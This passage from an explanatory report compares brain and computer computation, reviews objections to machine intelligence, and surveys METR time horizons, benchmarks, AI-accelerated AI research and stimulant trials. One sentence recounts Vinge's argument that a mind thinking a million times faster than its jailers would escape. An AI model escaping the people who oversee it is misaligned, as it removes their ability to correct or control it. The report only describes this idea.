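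These ratios don't mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person. In one tick, a processor core does a few simple operations, whereas a neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using some 86 billion of them at once, but it can't quickly do a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Muehlhauser and Salamon put the limit at about 100 sequential operations for anything the brain does rapidly, such as recognising a face in half a second; a computer can do billions in that time.

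Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. Suppose a signal must reach any other part of the brain and return within ten milliseconds. At 120 metres per second, it can travel 0.6 metres each way, so the brain can be at most 0.6 metres across. A sphere that wide holds about 110 litres, roughly 80 times the volume of a human brain. The skull therefore limits brain size much more than the speed of the fastest fibres does, but those fibres are thick, and a brain that used them everywhere would have little room for anything else. A computer under the same time limit could be about 1,000 kilometres across.

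A bigger brain would have other drawbacks. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain is 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and communication accounts for four fifths of the human cortex's energy use. Connecting neurons also gets harder as their number grows. Larger brains do have some economies of scale, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, because their neurons can fire less often and still carry enough information. Size is only a loose guide to intelligence. Human brains are 7.5 times larger than expected for a mammal of the same body weight, and bottlenose dolphins' brains are 5.3 times larger. These figures leave much of the difference between people and dolphins unexplained.

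The brain's great strength is that it runs on about 20 watts. Genewein and colleagues refer to current investment in gigawatt-scale AI infrastructure, and one gigawatt would power 50 million brains. Machines can therefore use far more energy than a brain could, but they may also need far more.

### How much computation a brain performs

Whether it has to depends on how much computation the brain does. The most careful attempt at an answer is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. His main method counts the signals that pass between neurons:

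- The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another.
- An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second.
- If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce what matters about each signal, it needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith checked this range against other methods, including one based on energy. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each FLOP in the brain involves at least one erasure, the brain can't do more FLOP per second than that. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than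 10²¹.

The range is wide because the assumptions are uncertain. The synapse count assumes that signals between neurons are the main work of the brain and that the chemistry inside each cell adds fairly little. It also estimates only what is needed to match the brain's performance, and a faithful copy of one particular brain might need far more.

How the brain's energy efficiency compares with a computer's depends on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI since 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at low precision and draws about 700 watts. If the brain also does 10¹⁵, it is about 35 times more efficient than the chip. At 10¹⁷ it is 3,500 times more efficient, and at 10¹³ the chip is more efficient. The common claim that the brain is far more efficient than any computer is plausible, but it depends on a figure that nobody has measured.

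Carlsmith also stressed that enough hardware is no use without the right software, and a simple calculation supports him. At his central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times that amount to train GPT-4, which was well short of AGI. Either the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith estimated, or it learns much more from the same amount (perhaps because it starts with abilities that evolved).

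### What an enhanced person could share

Brains and computers differ in more than speed and size. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve. The last column of this table is a judgement about how far enhancing people could provide each advantage.

| Advantage | What it means for an AI | Could an enhanced person share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | It can read several books in seconds | Partly, though a person still has to understand what comes in |
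| Internal processing speed | More computing power lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought | Hardly, except by handing work to a computer |
| Working memory and memorisation | It can hold and recall far more than a person | Partly, through notes, search and perhaps implants |
| Change of hardware | It can move to a better computer | No |
| Exact copying | It can duplicate its code and everything it has learned | No, since a clone would share only the genes |
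| Sharing what it learns | Identical copies can exchange the results of training directly | No, people have to use language |

Tools can therefore give people some of the benefit of the first three. The bottleneck is often the brain rather than the connection. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, and the commenter on *We have to Upgrade* also blames thinking speed more than bandwidth. Sharing knowledge directly between brains looks even harder because, as Bostrom argued, each brain represents ideas in its own way, with no standard format to copy. Only a person emulated on a computer could have all six advantages.

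The advantages have limits for machines too. Exchanging training results directly works best between copies of the same system. A system may also be unable to learn how to make decisions just from recordings of what another system did, because a learner who only watches can't always tell what caused what. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that communicating slowly has benefits. People can say so little per second that they have to form compact, abstract ideas to communicate at all. A machine without this limit might never need those abstractions. Language models seem to pick up many human abstractions from human writing, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

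### A thousand copies at ten times the speed

A worked example shows what copying and speed could provide. Suppose a company has an AI that is exactly as capable as one good researcher, thinks ten times as fast, and is cheap enough to run in a thousand copies. In one calendar year, the copies do

$$1{,}000 \times 10 = 10{,}000 \text{ person-years of work.}$$

That assumes human working hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, but a computer can run for all 8,760, which raises the total to about 44,000 person-years of work a year. DeepMind's minimum benchmark for superintelligence was a group of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. A group of 20,000 would do 200,000 person-years of work, which the thousand copies could equal in under five years.

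But equal labour need not produce equal results. Suppose a project takes a person five years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments to run. Thinking ten times faster cuts the thinking to three months but doesn't shorten the waiting, so the project still takes two years and nine months. The extra copies help only if someone can divide up the thinking or run the experiments side by side.

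Running more copies of a mind doesn't necessarily produce deeper thought. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the solution needs an idea that this kind of mind can't have, the chance is zero for any number of attempts. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts may be far from independent. Genewein and colleagues say that running more copies doesn't make any individual model more intelligent, although a well-organised group of copies might be more intelligent than one.

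This is Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity, but people may differ from his sped-up dog. Human brains have changed little in the past ten thousand years, yet people can now do mathematics that nobody could have followed at the start of that period, because each generation wrote down what it had learned and taught it to the next. For humans, more person-years have produced deeper thought as well as more of it. Vinge also took weak superhumanity seriously, arguing that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would find a way to escape.

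### Arguments that machines cannot get there

All of this assumes that a computer can do what a brain does. In 1993 Vinge wrote that the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had made widely respected arguments against practical machine intelligence.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. One reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and would still not understand Chinese.

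Philosophers still disagree about that exchange, but it matters little for AGI. The thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are excellent. If Searle is right, a machine could solve every problem a person can without understanding any of them, and still be AGI under the definitions based on performance or learning. Vinge was therefore wrong to treat the argument as an obstacle to building such a machine.

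Penrose's argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work, does concern what machines can do. It starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that, for any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules can't prove. Penrose argued that if a mathematician's reasoning followed such a set of rules, the mathematician could still see that the corresponding statement was true. Since the rules can't prove that statement, he concluded that human reasoning can't be following any such rules. He proposed that the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate.

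The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. That requires knowing that the rules are consistent, and people have no guarantee that their own reasoning is consistent. It often contains contradictions. A machine can also prove that *if* its rules are consistent, then the statement is true. Turing had made a related reply in 1950, writing that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no limits of this kind. Genewein and colleagues describe the view that computers can simulate every physical process as widely accepted but disputed, and cite Penrose as a dissenter. If Penrose is right about the physics, engineers might still build machines that use it.

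Other critics object that intelligence needs a body. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence depends on skills and a sense of what matters that people get from living in the world and that nobody can write down as rules. He was right about the rule-based programs of the time. But neural networks learn many things that nobody has written down as rules, and AI systems can learn by controlling robots or acting in simulated worlds. The objection is now more convincing as a claim about what training a machine needs than as a reason no machine could succeed.

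The most technical objection comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues. They accept that a computer could in principle think like a person, but argue that developers can't find the right program by training on data. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. They prove that any method that could do this efficiently for every possible pattern of behaviour could also solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. The time required would grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic computer could finish.

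The problem is the phrase "every possible pattern". In a 2024 reply, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argued that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviour are distributed. Human behaviour is one highly structured pattern, and neural networks may suit that kind of structure. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that real learning systems can't exploit what is special about it. Genewein and colleagues make the same general point about limits from complexity theory, which often describe the worst case, while approximate methods do well on the cases found in practice. A proof that covered all patterns would also seem to rule out learning to recognise photographs or write fluent English, which machines have already learned to do.

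### Ceilings, relative ease and dates

None of these objections shows that AGI is impossible, though that doesn't mean anyone will build it. A better reason to think that machines could surpass human intelligence is that no known law of physics limits them to a brain's size, power supply or signal speed. Genewein and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that AI would stop at or near the human level, at least when many systems work together. Limits above that level include the speed of light, the energy that computing requires and the time that real experiments take, but these are too general to show whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

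A living brain has a lower ceiling on intelligence than a machine because it can't be copied or moved to faster hardware, but theory doesn't limit it to the level of the most intelligent person alive today. The arguments suggest that small gains are easier to achieve by enhancing people, and very large gains by building machines.

Estimates of the brain's computing power are not very useful for predicting when AGI will arrive. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another minority thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year over the long run. At that rate, it would take about forty years to get from the lower figure to the higher one. Carlsmith's range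 of 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP per second leaves similar uncertainty. Going from the bottom to the top takes 34 years if only the price of hardware improves, but six years at DeepMind's estimate of tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which also counts rising investment and better algorithms. Neither figure includes the time needed to discover the right software, and theory offers no way to calculate that.

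## What measurements of AI systems show

Tests can show what existing AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, although the date when someone will find the right software for AGI can't be predicted from theory. The most widely cited measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person.

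### Time horizons

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has three steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks in software and AI research, and METR records how long they take. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours.
2. An AI model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
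3. METR finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the model succeeds four times in five.

The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

- $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time $t$.
- $h$ is the 50% horizon. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero, so $P$ is one half.
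- $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. So predicted success rises from 50% to 80% when tasks are roughly ten times shorter. The curve is symmetrical, so the model should also manage about 20% of tasks that are ten times longer than its 50% horizon, which would take a person about 120 hours. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them much sooner.

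The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives much of the series below.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
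| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week, on a newer set of tasks |

The 2025 paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. An increase from GPT-4's four minutes to a 40-hour week in 42 months is 600-fold, or just over nine doublings, which works out to one every four and a half months.

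The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview did even better, so METR reported only a lower bound. METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its set had too few long tasks.

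*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of METR's task suite, released in November 2026, which adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The lengths of the added tasks are at least partly estimates, so the new figure may be less reliable than it looks.

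Some critics, such as Nathan Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, reject the whole exercise. Witkin objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on contrived tasks. The sampling problem affects the level more than the trend. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible. The artificial tasks are a bigger problem. METR itself lists several ways they differ from real work, including automatic scoring, no need to deal with other agents, loose limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes.

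### Unfamiliar games and research mathematics

Scores on two other tests rose from almost zero to nearly perfect in little more than a year. ARC-AGI-3 is the set of unfamiliar games on which ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, and people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model in spring 2026, at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September with ARC Prize's standard software.

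Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came on the same day. The higher score was achieved with software that preserved the model's reasoning. Researchers call such surrounding software a harness. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects different harnesses, not progress over time, and 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The like-for-like gain in about six months was still more than a hundredfold.

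FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics test run by Epoch AI. Its problems are research-level, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

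The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI had updated FrontierMath in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of its problems across all levels. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems was faulty, and no model could have got credit for a faulty problem, the 5% score would correspond to about 9% of the sound problems. The corrections therefore can't account for much of the rise to 97.6%.

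A saturated test provides little information about AI ability in subjects it doesn't cover. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics. In these fields a computer can check whether an answer is right, which suits reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks without such a check.

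Tests also lose value as developers train systems on similar material. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that AI systems often score near the maximum on leading tests within two years of the tests' release, and that researchers have found questions from widely used tests in training data. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but developers can still train systems on invented questions of the same type.

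### Ordinary work, judgement and reliability

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do the work their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, estimated how often the company's agents (AI systems that use tools and act on their own) completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

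Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these figures gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend, but a working week is still nearly twenty times as long as the October horizon. The calculation uses only two data points for each month. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved.

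The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tools and impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from test scores would have given a horizon 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the usual forecasts imply.

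Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem. A company's own expert might do the same job up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. The rest probably comes from vague instructions, large bodies of old code and other difficulties that test designers remove. Naam's figures are a good reason not to assume that a system with a working-week horizon can replace an employee for a week, but they don't show that progress has stopped.

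AI systems' performance depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a model's training and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. METR found similar unevenness in its November tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

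In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted it to do. This suggests that raw problem-solving can improve without better judgement, though the evidence is his impression and that of other users, not a controlled comparison.

Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. A model with a 50% chance of completing each stage of a five-stage project finishes the whole project only 3% of the time. At 80% per stage it finishes 33% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 95% of the time. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* made this objection to METR's chart in May 2026, noting that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at the 50% standard and that METR published no figures for 95% or 99% success. Such figures would be hard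 to produce, because measuring a 1% failure rate takes hundreds of attempts and a set of tasks that has almost no errors.

Other tests measure consistency directly. ShellBench, built using more than 10 million real interactions with AI agents, gives agents everyday jobs involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats, and runs each job three times. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra came first but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the jobs. If the runs were independent, an agent that succeeded in 79% of them would pass all three about half the time. In one job, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts.

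Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions designed to test whether a model answers simple questions correctly every time. Google says leading models made significant progress on them over six months.

None of these tests tracks a model through months of learning on the job, because a test usually gives the model a fresh start and all the material it needs. The tests also involve no physical work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR acknowledged the narrow range of its own tasks and noted that AI abilities differ greatly between types of task.

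### Effective compute

Two measures of AI progress are test results, which show what models can do, and growth in computing power, one of the main things that improves them. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the calculations, the same hardware provides three times as much effective compute.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three rates of annual growth:

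- Hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar.
- Investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times.
- Better algorithms achieve the same result with about a third of the computing, which is a factor of 3.

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to 10 times a year. The first two factors alone give 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold annual growth in the largest training runs over the past decade.

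The third factor is harder to measure. Researchers choose a fixed level of performance, such as the 2012 record for recognising objects in photographs, and track how much computing it takes to reach that level again. For image recognition, the amount needed falls to about a third each year, a 3-fold annual gain. A newer estimate for modern models puts the gain at about 6-fold, which would raise the total growth in effective compute from 10 to 22.5 times a year. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies effective compute by ten billion and the higher rate by about 33 trillion, more than 3,000 times as much.

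The total could also be much lower. If investment kept growing 2.5 times a year, spending in five years would be almost 100 times what it is today, and at some point nobody will have the money. If investment stayed level while hardware and algorithms kept improving, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year, or about 1,800 times in five years instead of 100,000.

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways that AI abilities might grow with effective compute, and think the truth could lie anywhere between them. Each equal gain in ability may require multiplying effective compute by a constant factor. In that case, if effective compute grew tenfold each year, abilities would improve steadily without accelerating, and a slowdown in investment would directly slow progress. Alternatively, abilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, so the same tenfold yearly growth would make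 them increase exponentially.

### AI that helps build AI

If AI systems can do AI research, they can speed up the search for better algorithms, and progress might then accelerate without more investment. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on this feedback. Two companies now say that their models do a substantial part of this research.

Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Because a person directs the intern, this claim need not conflict with the 35% success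 rate on tasks of four to eight hours, which counts only unaided successes.

Independent tests have produced less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they match the pattern of strong execution and weaker judgement in METR's tests.

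The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test of AI models on a more measurable problem, training a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers compete at this, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes about 16 hours of human work, costing roughly $2,500. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run improving an already highly refined version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. By METR's estimate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. That estimate is rough, and stronger models have appeared since.

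The most important evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they had access to internal data and interviewed researchers. Their main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

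METR's estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic may therefore have been partly catching up from a position that its earlier scores understated.

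Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The contradiction with METR is smaller than it seems, because the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.9 from 2. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

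It is harder to tell whether AI caused the acceleration, and outsiders can't check METR's answer because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Both claims could be true, since a company can spend more on experiments, data and staff without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But if Imas and Garicano are right, METR's 80% is probably too high.

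In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. Even with such a large personal gain, the company's gain could still be much smaller. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, and for asking questions that people find hard to answer accurately.

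OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect on the final result. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per OpenAI researcher each day, up from 0.5. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since late 2024. The rate of improvement is only 17% higher after an elevenfold increase in agents' working time, though the benefits may take a while to appear.

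People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist said that an agent had suggested important ones. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So AI is very probably speeding up AI research, by an amount between slight and large, but mostly as an assistant.

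### Whether current methods will stall

LeCun and Marcus have argued for years that today's approach can't reach human-level intelligence. LeCun specifically criticizes large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text and write their answers one piece at a time. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported.

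One of LeCun's arguments is that errors accumulate. Suppose a model has a fixed chance $e$ of going wrong at each step and never recovers. Its chance of completing $n$ steps correctly is

$$(1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of finishing without an error is 37% for a task of 100 steps and about 0.004% for one of 1,000. For an error rate of $e$ per step, the chance falls to one half after roughly $0.69/e$ steps, so doubling the length of a task a model can finish requires halving its error rate.

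The time horizons test this argument fairly directly. A 600-fold increase since GPT-4 would require an error rate 600 times lower, or models that correct their own mistakes. Models now do correct many of their mistakes, for example by running a program and reading the error message, so the assumption that they never recover was wrong. Accumulating errors still help explain why agents are unreliable, but they haven't put a fixed limit on the length of task agents can complete.

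LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. A more cautious version of the argument has held up better, because describing the object's motion is much easier than controlling a robot to catch it.

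Marcus says his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), was about the limits of pure scaling, which means making neural networks bigger and training them on more data. He attributes many of the recent gains to additions such as tools for running code, checks on answers and better harnesses. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support this, since changing the harness raised the same model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But scores with the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 62.7% across successive models, so better harnesses can't be the whole explanation.

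AI progress could continue even if Marcus is right about pure scaling, because developers don't rely on scaling alone. They added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then tools and longer reasoning, and scores kept rising. If "hitting a wall" is read as a forecast that progress would soon flatten, it was badly wrong about programming and mathematics. Marcus's warnings about reliability, and his view that the new techniques work best in areas like coding, have held up much better. METR's judgement tests, ShellBench and OpenAI's own data all support these points.

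Progress could still stall if investment stops growing, or if developers run short of useful problems with checkable answers before models learn to handle work without them. Genewein and colleagues accept that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a major one arising in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and METR says it isn't confident in this conclusion.

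## What controlled trials on people show

Researchers can test many forms of enhancement directly in randomised controlled trials. They assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison, such as a dummy pill, then give everyone the same test. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference in their scores probably comes from the treatment.

Trials use many different tests, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale:

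$$d = \frac{\text{average score with treatment} - \text{average score without}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

An effect of $d = 0.2$ would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Multiplying $d$ by 15 converts it to IQ points, in this case 3. The conversion only illustrates the size of the effect. IQ combines many abilities, so someone who gains 0.2 standard deviations on a test of attention has not gained 3 points of IQ.

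### Stimulant drugs

In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies of three prescription stimulants. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and d-amphetamine for one or the other in some countries. The volunteers were healthy adults who had slept normally, and most studies tested them 1.5 to 2.5 hours after a dose.

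| Drug | Studies | Average effect | Equivalent in IQ points | Clearest gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 1.8 | Updating what one holds in memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 3.2 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back a response (0.27) |
| d-amphetamine | 10 | 0.21, but possibly zero | 3.2 | None |

The average effect of d-amphetamine equals that of methylphenidate, but results varied so much between studies that the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.47. Roberts and colleagues conclude that d-amphetamine produces no improvement, but their data don't establish this, because the interval is also compatible with a moderate benefit.

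The other two averages are probably a little too high, because another 22 papers met the criteria but gave no usable figures, and many of them reported no effect. The analysis also covers only single doses, so it can't show what happens to someone who takes the drug for a whole term. An earlier review that Roberts and colleagues discuss found that modafinil did more for people who had missed a night's sleep, but restoring a tired person's normal performance doesn't raise it above normal.

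Most of these studies used short, simple tests. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested the same three drugs on a harder task, the knapsack problem. The player sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. The obvious strategy is to keep taking the item with the highest value per kilogram, but this can fail. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth $66, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $50 each. A player who takes the 6 kg item first, because it has the most value per kilogram, has no room for either of the others and ends up with $66 instead of $100.

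Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart, and took one of the drugs or a placebo each time. The trial was double-blind, so neither the volunteers nor the staff who tested them knew what each capsule contained. At each visit, the volunteers attempted eight problems twice.

The volunteers found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not change this significantly. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved six more items in or out of the knapsack. On d-amphetamine they spent 19 more seconds and made seven more moves. But each move achieved less on all three drugs, as if the problem had become 1.5 points harder on a scale of 0 to 4. The volunteers' first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were searching less systematically. The value of their final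 answers fell slightly.

People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, while weaker performers tended to rise above average. A sample of forty people recruited on a campus is too small to be conclusive, but the result is a bad sign for a method meant to make the most capable people even more capable.

People who take stimulants often overestimate how much the drugs help them. *Enhancement stimulants* reports on a double-blind trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect. The trial found no drug effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and other abilities, yet the volunteers thought they had done better on the drug. Surveys of satisfied users are therefore weak evidence about a drug's effects, and the same problem comes up later with AI tools.

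### Memory training and weak currents

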